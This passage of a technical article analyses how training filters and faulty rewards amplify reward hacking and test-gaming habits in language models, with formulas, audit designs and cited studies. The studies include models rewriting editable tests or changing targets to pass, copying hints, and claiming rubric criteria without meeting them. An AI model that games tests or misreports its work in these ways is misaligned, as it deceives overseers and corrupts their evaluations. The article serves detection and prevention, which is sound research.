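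Repeated filtering can still work much better than retraining without a filter. Yi and colleagues trained a generator on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its outputs that a verifier scored as most realistic. Its error on a standard measure of image quality fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, image quality got much worse. Weaker verifiers produced smaller gains, and some made the images worse.

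Raters may also change as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. The loop then has many possible end states, and an output with a large enough head start can dominate because users come to prefer it. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, airplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. But the simulated users preferred airplanes from the start and adjusted by only 1% per round, so we can learn little from this run about how much the drift contributed.

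### Mixing in fixed data

A developer can limit compounding by adding data from a fixed pool to every round. Let c be the share of each round's data that comes from filtered traces, and m the habit's frequency in the pool. If the model copies the mixture, the habit's next frequency is

p_next = (1 − c) × m + c × p × R / [1 + p × (R − 1)]

Suppose half of each round's data comes from a pool in which 5% of traces show the habit. With filter B, the habit rises to 6.7% after one round and 12% after ten, and it settles near 13%. The next table gives the final level for other mixtures, including pools in which nobody special-cases tests:

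| Share of data from the pool | Final level, habit in 5% of the pool | Final level, habit absent from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 77% |
| 20% | 57% | 54% |
| 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 80% | 6% | 0% |

The pool's size can matter more than its purity. While the habit is rare, filtering multiplies its frequency by about R, and mixing multiplies that by c, the filtered traces' share of the data. If c × R is above 1, the habit grows until it is common, even if the pool is free of it. For filter B, this happens when c is above 57%.

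Ferbach and colleagues derive a condition of the same form. If c × K is below 1, the KL divergence between the model and the pool never exceeds ln[(1 − c)/(1 − cK)]. This bound holds if less than half of the data is curated when users choose between two candidates, or less than a quarter when they choose among four. A loop that doesn't meet the condition may still be stable. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a third of the data curated, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

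The pool must stay fixed to keep the habit from taking over. If a developer instead makes half the training data unfiltered traces from the latest model, filter B raises the habit to 20% after five rounds rather than 47%. The habit still takes over eventually, because each batch of unfiltered traces contains more of it than the last.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough fixed data leads to a single end state, whatever the users preferred at first. In their experiment, when 90% of the data was real, all ten classes stayed close to 10% for 20 rounds. When half was real, the four classes they were trying to protect fell to between 5.9% and 7.7%. These results support the general idea more than the theorem, because under the experiment's settings the theorem's condition would allow less than one part in ten billion of model-generated data. They acknowledge that the theorem's constants are worst-case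 values.

Stronger selection calls for a larger pool of real data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator when attackers manipulated the choices. But a large pool also holds back the improvements the developer wants.

### Creature words in ChatGPT

A feedback loop is complete when a filter or reward favors a habit, training makes the habit more common, and the new model's outputs carry it into later training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the best-documented real example, a harmless one in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

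After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. It was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

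OpenAI then compared outputs with and without the two words on the same training tasks. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This shows the direction of the bias but not its size, so we can't calculate R from it. Mentioning a goblin may also have been reasonable when the user had asked for a playful style. The more obvious fault was that the habit spread to users who hadn't asked for that style.

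OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as the words became more common in training samples with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Growth in actual use was much less even. According to PC Gamer, mentions of goblins rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the Nerdy personality and 64% with the default one, but fell with the Efficient and Professional personalities.

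OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain words such as "goblin" and "gremlin", the model produces more of them, and some of its outputs become fine-tuning data for later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with these words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

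All three links are therefore present, but their relative importance is unclear. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so both the reward and the reused outputs could have contributed to its increase. OpenAI did not report a comparison that separates their effects.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favored the words, and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. The filtering matters because removing a bias may only bring R back to about 1, which leaves a habit as common as it was. The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against creature words to its coding product, Codex.

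### Missing labels at Cursor

Jackson and colleagues describe an error in the training loop for Cursor's Composer model, which issues tool calls to read files or run commands. Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. The error involved no wrong verdict, but the discarded attempts never received a negative reward, so Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail.

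Suppose that the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure (Jackson and colleagues do not give the actual values). An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success then gets −0.6 on average, while an attempt discarded for a broken tool call has no effect, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training makes the honest attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to 1, broken tool calls can become more likely even though no update rewards them.

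Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, which is worse than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

A hard filter would not have had this problem. It trains only on accepted traces, so discarding a broken call has the same effect as rejecting it, and the habit's acceptance rate is zero. Discarding is an advantage only when rejection is penalized, as in reinforcement learning. The error would also be hard to find by checking verdicts, because the affected traces have none. A developer would have to count how many traces with and without the habit never receive a verdict.

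Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, but the reward didn't penalize asking too much, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both habits arose in a complete loop, in which users' reactions to each version of Composer help train the next. But Jackson and colleagues do not report how common broken tool calls were in each version, so the case doesn't show whether the habit compounded at a steady rate.

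### Habits inherited from a teacher

A habit can also pass from one model to another and spread later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it can pass by finding the right expression, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always succeeds. A separate program checks whether the model solved the original problem.

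Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO, using the editable test as the reward, and two learned to hack. They then collected about 16,000 traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 traces that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks.

This filter let the habit through but can hardly have amplified it. It accepted about 97% of all traces, so R could not have been much above 1. After fine-tuning on these traces, the six models that had not hacked before still almost never hacked. The amplification came when they went through the same reinforcement learning as before. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to hack within 100 steps, by Gupta and Joshi's count, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B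 and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 traces and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three cases. At 5%, the training set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the larger set that had left the model's hacking rate below 20%. A higher share also made hacking start earlier.

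Some evidence suggests that the models learned a particular trick from the teacher's traces. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered hacking without those traces, always changed the target instead. This compares only two models of different sizes, so the difference may have other causes. The tendency to hack also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where a judge model flagged 38% of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions as hacks, up from 3% before any of this training.

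To keep the model from inheriting the hack, Khalifa and colleagues kept only the teacher's traces that solved the original problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these traces and repeated the same reinforcement learning, with the test still editable. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. The developer has to check the true quality of the traces only once, before fine-tuning. But this model had not hacked without the teacher's examples, so the result doesn't show that a clean start would protect a model that can discover the hack by itself.

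The experiment shows that a habit can persist at a near-zero rate after fine-tuning and then spread under a faulty reward. It did not complete the loop, because nobody trained another model on the hacking model's traces.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar inheritance on science questions, where a judge model grades answers against a rubric. One model was first fine-tuned on answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without supplying the required content. After 600 steps, a search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of its answers. The search flagged 1.7% of answers from a model that started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on the student's own answers.

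When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Both models had the same faulty judge, so the difference came from their training before reinforcement learning. Here too, the evidence covers the habit passing from teacher to student and then growing, but not a second generation.

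## Estimating the correlation from logs and audits

A developer needs only a filter's logs and a way to detect a known habit to predict whether the filter will make that habit more common in the next round. Together they give the acceptance ratio, R. The logs don't show which traces were good, so the developer also needs audits to find out whether the quality of traces with the habit justifies their acceptance rate.

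### Calculating the acceptance ratio

The developer runs the detector on every trace in a batch, including the rejected ones, and compares the acceptance rates with and without the habit. If n1 traces show the habit and n0 don't, the standard error of the logarithm of R is about

√[(1 − A1)/(n1 × A1) + (1 − A0)/(n0 × A0)]

In the earlier example, filter B accepted 90.5% of 500 traces with a test-gaming habit and 51.4% of 9,500 other traces, so R is 1.76. The formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.70 to 1.82. Even a batch of 1,000 traces would give an interval of 1.58 to 1.96, well above 1.

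The formula treats traces as independent, but several attempts at one task tend to pass or fail together. The bootstrap allows for this. The developer draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each drawn task, recalculates R, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

When rewards are graded, the developer can compare average rewards instead of acceptance rates. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it investigated its models' habit of mentioning goblins. It also found that most uses of "frog", another creature word, were legitimate, so detecting a habit by its vocabulary can overstate how often it occurs.

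### Errors in the habit detector

For a rare habit, a detector's false alarms usually distort R more than its misses do. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the traces with the habit (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In filter B's batch, it flags 450 of the 500 traces with the habit and 475 of the 9,500 without it, so more than half of the flagged traces don't show the habit. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's verdicts, the filter accepts 70.4% of flagged traces and 51.7% of unflagged ones, and the measured R is 1.36 instead of 1.76.

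Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99% would increase the measured R only to 1.39, while raising its specificity to 99% would increase it to 1.62. If the habit appeared in 0.5% of traces, the original detector would give an R of 1.06, which a developer could easily dismiss.

A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical screening to scores from judge models. For a habit detector, it becomes

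true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's index for the detector. In the example, the detector flags 9.25% of all traces and 12.2% of accepted ones, which the formula converts to true shares of 5% and 8.5%. Dividing the odds for 8.5% by the odds for 5% again gives an R of 1.76.

The error rates are estimated from a hand-labeled sample, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, it took about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They suggest first labeling about ten examples of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible.

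For the 5% habit, about 186 of 200 labels should go to traces without it, because uncertainty about false alarms matters most. Even with this split, the margin of error on the habit's share is about ±3.6 percentage points, which is too wide for a habit this rare. It may be easier to have people check the flagged traces. Once they remove the false alarms, the measured R is 1.75, even though the detector still misses 50 traces with the habit.

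The formula also requires the detector to have the same error rates on accepted and rejected traces. The rates could easily differ for test-gaming, since well-disguised special-casing may be both harder to detect and more likely to pass. The hand-labeled sample should therefore include enough accepted and rejected traces to compare the detector's error rates on each.

### Designing an audit

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare a quick diagnostic test with a slower, more reliable one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reviews mistakes that are easy to make in such comparisons, and most of them have counterparts in filter audits.

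The developer should write down what counts as the habit and as a good trace before looking at any verdicts. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a test's threshold after seeing the results overstates the test's accuracy, especially in small studies. Similarly, a developer who adjusts the definition of special-casing until the filter's errors correlate with it will overstate the correlation.

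The next step is to divide the traces into those with and without the habit and draw a random sample from each group, because choosing the most blatant examples would be misleading. Medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to select extreme cases. In a review of 184 studies cited by Pavlou and colleagues, this overestimated a test's performance threefold compared with recruiting everyone from one population. The sample should also contain at most one attempt per task where possible. If a verifier's errors on eight attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.53, as in a measurement mentioned earlier, the eight attempts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

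Auditors should not know the filter's verdict. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, written for root-canal dentistry, warn that assessors who know a test's result may let it influence their judgment, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a program passed its tests may search less carefully for bugs.

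The audit's methods must also be independent of the filter's. If the audit reuses the filter's tests, or relies on a judge model that misses the same tricks, it will repeat some of the filter's mistakes. Suppose auditors examine 200 traces with the test-gaming habit, of which 180 are bad, and filter B accepted 162 of those 180. If the auditors mistake half of the 162 for good work, their estimate of F1 falls only from 90% to 82%, but their estimate of q1, the share of good traces, rises from 10% to about 50%. Traces with the habit would then appear as good as the others, and their high acceptance rate would seem largely deserved.

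Some traces will be too ambiguous to label. Dropping them would leave only the easy cases, so the developer should report them separately and calculate the error rates twice, once counting the ambiguous traces as good and once counting them as bad.

### Audit results for filter B

A random sample of 400 traces from filter B's batch would contain about 20 with the habit, and about 18 of those would be bad. If the filter had accepted 16 of the 18, the 95% interval for F1 would run from 0.67 to 0.97. That is enough to establish that F1 is much higher than F0, provided someone calculates the two rates separately. But the sample would contain only about two good traces with the habit, far too few to estimate T1. If the habit appeared in only 0.5% of traces, the whole sample would contain about two traces with it, good or bad.

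Auditing 200 traces from each group costs the same and gives much better estimates. The table shows typical results, rounded to whole traces:

| | With the habit | Without the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad traces in the audit | 180 | 100 |
| Bad traces the filter had accepted | 162 | 8 |
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) | 0.08 (0.04–0.15) |
| Good traces in the audit | 20 | 100 |
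| Good traces the filter had accepted | 19 | 95 |
| True positive rate (95% interval) | 0.95 (0.76–0.99) | 0.95 (0.89–0.98) |

The developer needs intervals for the differences as well as for the separate rates. F1 − F0 is 0.82, with an interval of about 0.73 to 0.87. T1 − T0 is zero, with an interval of about −0.19 to +0.07. The second interval is wide because the audit found only 20 good traces with the habit. This matters little here because the formula that splits the acceptance gap into merit and error multiplies T1 − T0 by q1, which is only about 0.10. An error of 0.19 would shift the result by about 0.02.

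Smaller differences require many more audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 30% and 15%, a developer needs about 120 bad traces with the habit and 120 without it. Detecting a difference between 20% and 15% takes about 900 of each. If the habit occurs mainly on hard tasks, part of any difference may come from the tasks' difficulty.

### Audits that favor accepted traces

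To estimate T and F, auditors must examine rejected traces as well as accepted ones. An audit of only the accepted traces, which enter the training set, measures precision, the share of accepted traces that are good. Low precision for traces with a habit doesn't show that the filter favors the habit. Filter B's precision is 10.5% with the habit and 92.3% without it, but filter A, whose errors are independent of the habit, also has a large gap, from 41.3% with the habit to 86.4% without it.

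Auditors can examine a smaller share of rejected traces than of accepted ones if they correct for the difference afterwards. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares several corrections for medical studies in which patients with positive results are more likely to get a confirming test. Inverse probability weighting is the easiest to apply to traces. If auditors examine 40% of accepted traces and 10% of rejected ones, each audited trace counts as 2.5 traces if the filter accepted it and as 10 if the filter rejected it.

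Without the weights, this audit would overestimate F0. Among bad traces without the habit, the auditors would see about 150 that filter B accepted and 437.5 that it rejected, for an F0 of 25.5%. Applying the weights restores these counts to 375 and 4,375, which gives the true F0 of 7.9%. The developer also needs weights to estimate the filter's overall error rate from an audit of equal numbers of traces with and without the habit. The unweighted audit in the table has an overall false positive rate of 61%, compared with 15% in the full batch.

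Weighting cannot make up for having almost no data. Filter B's batch contains only 2.5 good traces with the habit that the filter rejected, so an audit of 10% of rejected traces will usually find none of them. The true T1 is 95%, but the estimate is 100% if the audit finds none of these traces and 83% if it finds one, because that trace counts as 10. A simulation study of medical screening, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same general problem when false negatives are few. A developer who needs T1 should therefore audit more of the rejected traces with the habit.

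The weights are also correct only if the decision to audit a trace depended solely on recorded facts, such as the filter's verdict and whether the trace showed the habit. If auditors pick traces that look suspicious to them, the correct weights are unknown.

### Combining audits with cheap labels

A judge model can label every trace at low cost, but its labels are less reliable than an audit. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines a few reliable labels with many cheap ones, without assuming that the cheap ones are accurate. To estimate q1, the share of traces with the habit that are good, the developer calculates

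estimate = a + λ × (j_rest − j_audited)

Here a is the share of audited traces that the auditors called good, j_audited is the share of those same traces that the judge called good, j_rest is the share of unaudited traces that the judge called good, and λ is a weight. If the judge is too lenient, it raises j_audited and j_rest equally, so the bias cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference reflects how the audited sample happens to differ from the rest. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

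Suppose auditors find that 20 of 200 traces with the habit are good (10%), while the judge rates 60 of the 200 as good (30%). In a much larger set of unaudited traces with the habit, the judge rates 27.5% as good, so the audited sample seems to contain slightly too many good traces. With λ = 0.34, the estimated share of good traces drops from 10% to 10 + 0.34 × (27.5 − 30), or about 9.2%.

The choice of λ affects the margin of error. Suppose the judge approves 95% of good traces and 20% of bad ones. The audits alone have a margin of about 4.2 points. Using the judge's labels at full weight (λ = 1) raises it to 5.4, because the judge's mistakes add more noise than its labels remove. The best value of λ is about 0.34, which lowers the margin to 3.6, the same as auditing 268 traces instead of 200. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ from the data so that poor labels from the judge don't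 make the result worse than the audits alone.

The audits used for this correction must come from the same habit group as the traces it is applied to. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be otherwise, using two AI models in place of two habit groups. Judge models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at grading its answers, with Youden's indices of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen with one judge and 22 points worse with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

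Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points. So separate labels help, but a judge this poor can still distort the result.

Lee and colleagues show that shared error rates work when a judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. A developer looking for habit-correlated error can't assume the judge's errors are independent in this way.

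Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in Youden's index (J) between the two groups, with an interval. For filter B, J is 0.05 with the habit and 0.87 without it, so the problem would be obvious. But equal indices don't prove independence. If a filter's acceptance rates for good and bad traces are both 10 points higher when the habit is present, J is the same in both groups, but R is higher than it would be without the bias. A developer should therefore report the differences in T and F separately.

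### Weighting traces by precision

A developer who has audited both groups can use the results to weight each accepted trace by the precision of its group. For filter B, a trace with the habit would get a weight of 0.105 and any other trace a weight of 0.923. The developer can multiply each trace's contribution to the training loss by its weight, or keep each trace with a probability equal to its weight.

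The 452.5 accepted traces with the habit then count as 47.5, and the other 4,887.5 count as 4,512.5. The habit's share of the training data falls from 8.5% to 1.0%, the same as with a perfect filter. With an audit of 200 traces per group, uncertainty in the habit's precision alone would put this share between about 0.7% and 1.6%.

The weights correct how often the habit appears, but they don't separate good traces from bad ones within a group. About 90% of the remaining traces with the habit are still wrong. The share of bad traces in the whole training set falls from 14.6% to 8.5%, and most of those that remain don't have the habit. Dropping every trace with the habit would lower the share slightly further, to 7.7%, but would also remove 47.5 good traces. That loss is small for test-gaming but would be large for a habit that often accompanies good work.

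Weighting also depends on the detector. Only 41% of the traces flagged by the detector described earlier have the habit, so flagged traces keep much more of their weight. Traces with the habit that the detector missed keep almost all of theirs. Traces with the habit then make up 4.6% of the weighted data instead of 1.0%, which is about the same share as before filtering.

The weights go out of date as the model changes, because precision depends on both the filter and the model's work. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If a developer suspects a habit, each measurement should give separate rates for outputs with and without the habit, since filters A and B have the same overall rates. Developers can also detect some problems before training, as in the audit that used 16 solutions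 per coding problem to find weak tests.

### Why the verifier's record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of a verifier's record can replace information about true quality. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, X and Y. In one world X is right and Y is wrong, and in another the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training produces the same answers, rewards and model weights. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore give the same output in both worlds, and that output will be wrong in one of them. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because those would also be the same in both worlds.

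The same argument applies to attempts to control training. An update that makes wrong answers rarer in one world makes right answers rarer in the other. A KL penalty, for example, can't guarantee that training makes wrong answers rarer, because it contains no information about which answers are wrong.

The proof rules out a general guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task if it uses outside knowledge. A programmer who sees a patch that only looks up the tested inputs knows it isn't a real fix, even though the verifier accepted it. Calculating R is also consistent with the proof, because R predicts whether a habit will spread but doesn't establish whether it is wrong.

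### When wrong answers gain on right ones

Moya and colleagues' condition for accepted wrong answers to gain on right ones, which appeared earlier in words, depends on how updates affect different groups of answers. For each group, let d be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. Let w be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then w grows if

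(d_wrong − d_right) · (d_right − d_rejected) + w × |d_wrong − d_right|² > 0

where "right" and "wrong" refer to accepted answers. The dot product is positive when two directions are similar and negative when they are opposed, so the first term can work for or against wrong answers.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on a model small enough for them to calculate every probability. At the start, the verifier accepted two thirds of all answers and w was 0.3, which made the second term 1.2. They then changed only the features of the rejected answers, so that the first term started at +1, −1 or −3. With +1, accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With −1, it rose for longer before it fell. With −3, accuracy and acceptance rose together throughout. The accepted answers were the same in all three cases, so whether hacking takes over can depend on which answers the verifier rejects.

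A model can improve even as w rises. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while w rises from 10% to 20%, the share of right answers increases from 45% to 64%. Accuracy falls only when the loss from a rising w exceeds the gain from rising acceptance. A developer can estimate w at any point in training by auditing a random sample of accepted answers.

### Correcting the updates with audits

Moya and colleagues also use audits during training. At each step, auditors check some of the accepted answers. The method uses the mistakes they find to estimate the direction that makes accepted wrong answers more likely, then moves the model in the opposite direction. If auditors check a random quarter of the accepted answers, each mistake they find counts four times.

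A correction against wrong answers could also make right answers less likely, since the two may share many features. To limit this, Moya and colleagues first remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, a step they call projection. Their verifier accepts every right answer, so if the acceptance rate stays fixed, making accepted wrong answers less likely must make right answers more likely.

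They tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and an otherwise wrong answer, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right, copied and rejected answers. They then trained it for 20 rounds, sampling 320 answers in total. The table gives averages over five runs, except for the first row, which is the shared starting model:

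| Training | Accepted answers audited | Answers accepted | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

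Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. With the projected correction, an average of 72 audits per run was nearly as effective as 293. Projection made the model improve faster but did not raise its final accuracy. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

The results are strong evidence that audits can stop this hack, but weaker evidence that the correction is the best way to use them. When auditors check every accepted answer, the developer knows the true quality of all the answers, because every answer the verifier rejects is wrong. The obvious alternative is to give audited mistakes no reward and run ordinary GRPO, but Moya and colleagues don't report a comparison with it.

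Real filters also reject some good work, so accepted mistakes could become rarer without the model becoming more accurate. The auditors in this experiment also never made errors, and they had only one trick to find.

Which answers are audited also matters. In a related simulation with a small neural network, auditors checked the same set of answers throughout training. Hacking remained common when that set covered only a small fraction of the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. In the language model experiment, every accepted answer had a chance of being audited, so no part of the hack was always excluded from audits.

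## Ruling out other explanations and finding unlisted habits

An acceptance ratio calculated from a whole batch can make a habit appear to hurt a trace's chance of passing when it actually helps. This can happen if the habit occurs mainly on hard tasks, where filters accept few traces.

### Hacks cluster on certain tasks

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted ways to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. They then made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffles. Most of the five models cheated in a steadily larger share of games as difficulty rose. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 coding tasks, similarly found that more models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the limit of what they could solve.

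Hacking rates vary with a task's ambiguity and type as well as its difficulty. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, found far more hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the hacking rate ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% depending on the type of task. It was lowest where the data contained nothing to learn, so no honest solution could score well.

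The next table shows how clustering affects the acceptance ratio, R. Half of the 10,000 traces come from easy tasks and half from hard ones, and the habit appears in 2% of the easy half and 18% of the hard half.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the habit | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 95 (95%) | 360 (40%) | 455 (45.5%) |
| Traces without the habit | 4,900 | 4,100 | 9,000 |
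| Accepted | 4,410 (90%) | 820 (20%) | 5,230 (58.1%) |
| Acceptance ratio | 1.06 | 2.00 | 0.78 |

The filter favors the habit on both kinds of task, yet the pooled ratio is below 1. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

The pooled figure is accurate for the training data, where the habit's share falls from 10% to 8.0% because hard tasks make up half of the original traces but only a fifth of the accepted ones. But a model learns what to do given a prompt, and on hard tasks the habit rises from 18% of the original traces to 30.5% of the accepted ones. A model that copied the accepted traces' frequencies separately for easy and hard prompts would show the habit in 16.3% of its traces on the original mix of tasks. One that did not distinguish between them would show it in 8.0%. A real model would probably fall in between, so a developer who saw only the pooled ratio could expect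 a decline and get an increase.

The remedy is to compare attempts at the same task, as best-of-n and GRPO already do. For each task, let n1 attempts show the habit and n0 not, out of n in total, and let the filter accept k1 and k0 of them. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio, a standard tool in epidemiology, combines the tasks:

within-task R = Σ(k1 × n0 / n) / Σ(k0 × n1 / n)

Treating the two columns of the table as two large tasks gives (93.1 + 295.2) / (88.2 + 147.6) = 1.65. A task adds nothing to either sum if all or none of its attempts show the habit, because there are no attempts with and without the habit to compare.

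A developer with only one attempt per task has to group similar tasks instead. The pass rate among traces without the habit is a better measure of difficulty than the filter's overall pass rate, because a hack that passes every time makes a hard task look easy.

Attempts at the same task can still differ in how well they are going. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with a task going badly and that rose before hacks. Steering the model away from this pattern lowered its hack rate from 97% to 39%. Steering it away from a pattern for impossible tasks lowered the rate only to 80%, close to the 83% for an unrelated pattern, nostalgia. Hacks may therefore come mostly from attempts that would otherwise have failed. If so, even a within-task comparison understates how much a hack improves an attempt's chances, although it still describes what the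 filter selects.

### The accepted-error formula

Difficulty also affects how many of the accepted traces are wrong. Let a be the model's solve rate on a task, meaning the share of its attempts that are good, and e the filter's false positive rate. If the filter never rejects good work, the share of accepted traces that are wrong is

(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

The numerator is the share of all attempts that are bad but accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted. With e fixed at 0.05, the result depends heavily on the solve rate:

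| Solve rate | Accepted traces that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 71% |

The filter would seem very lenient toward a habit found only on tasks with a 2% solve rate, even though it accepts one bad trace in 20 on every task.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue against sampling many attempts per problem. A model that first passes a problem on its sixteenth attempt probably has a very low solve rate on it, so that pass is more likely to be a false positive than a first pass on the second attempt. Extra attempts therefore add problems whose accepted traces are wrong more and more often.

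To check this, they sampled up to eight solutions to each math problem from Qwen3-8B and used a verifier that matches final answers. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail, and mathematicians with PhDs examined 100 accepted solutions from each group. The mathematicians judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Since the verifier had matched the final answers, many of these errors were presumably flaws in the reasoning.

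Real filters also reject correct work, and they may do so more often on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. If the true positive rate is T, the first term of the denominator becomes a × T, which makes the wrong share even larger. Such a verifier would also seem to reject good traces because of any habit that is more common on hard problems, even if the difficulty of the problems were the real cause.

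Sampling more attempts per problem can still improve accuracy, even when it produces more matches to wrong reference answers. Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0" and trained models on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With 16 attempts per problem, the model found a solution matching a false "0" 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. But after four rounds, the model trained with 16 attempts was more accurate (19.1% against 12.7%).

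### Editing traces so that only the habit changes

Comparing attempts at the same task doesn't show whether the filter responds to the habit or to something that accompanies it. To find out, the developer can edit a trace so that only the habit changes, then run the filter on both versions. The average difference over many such pairs is the habit's causal effect on the filter's score.

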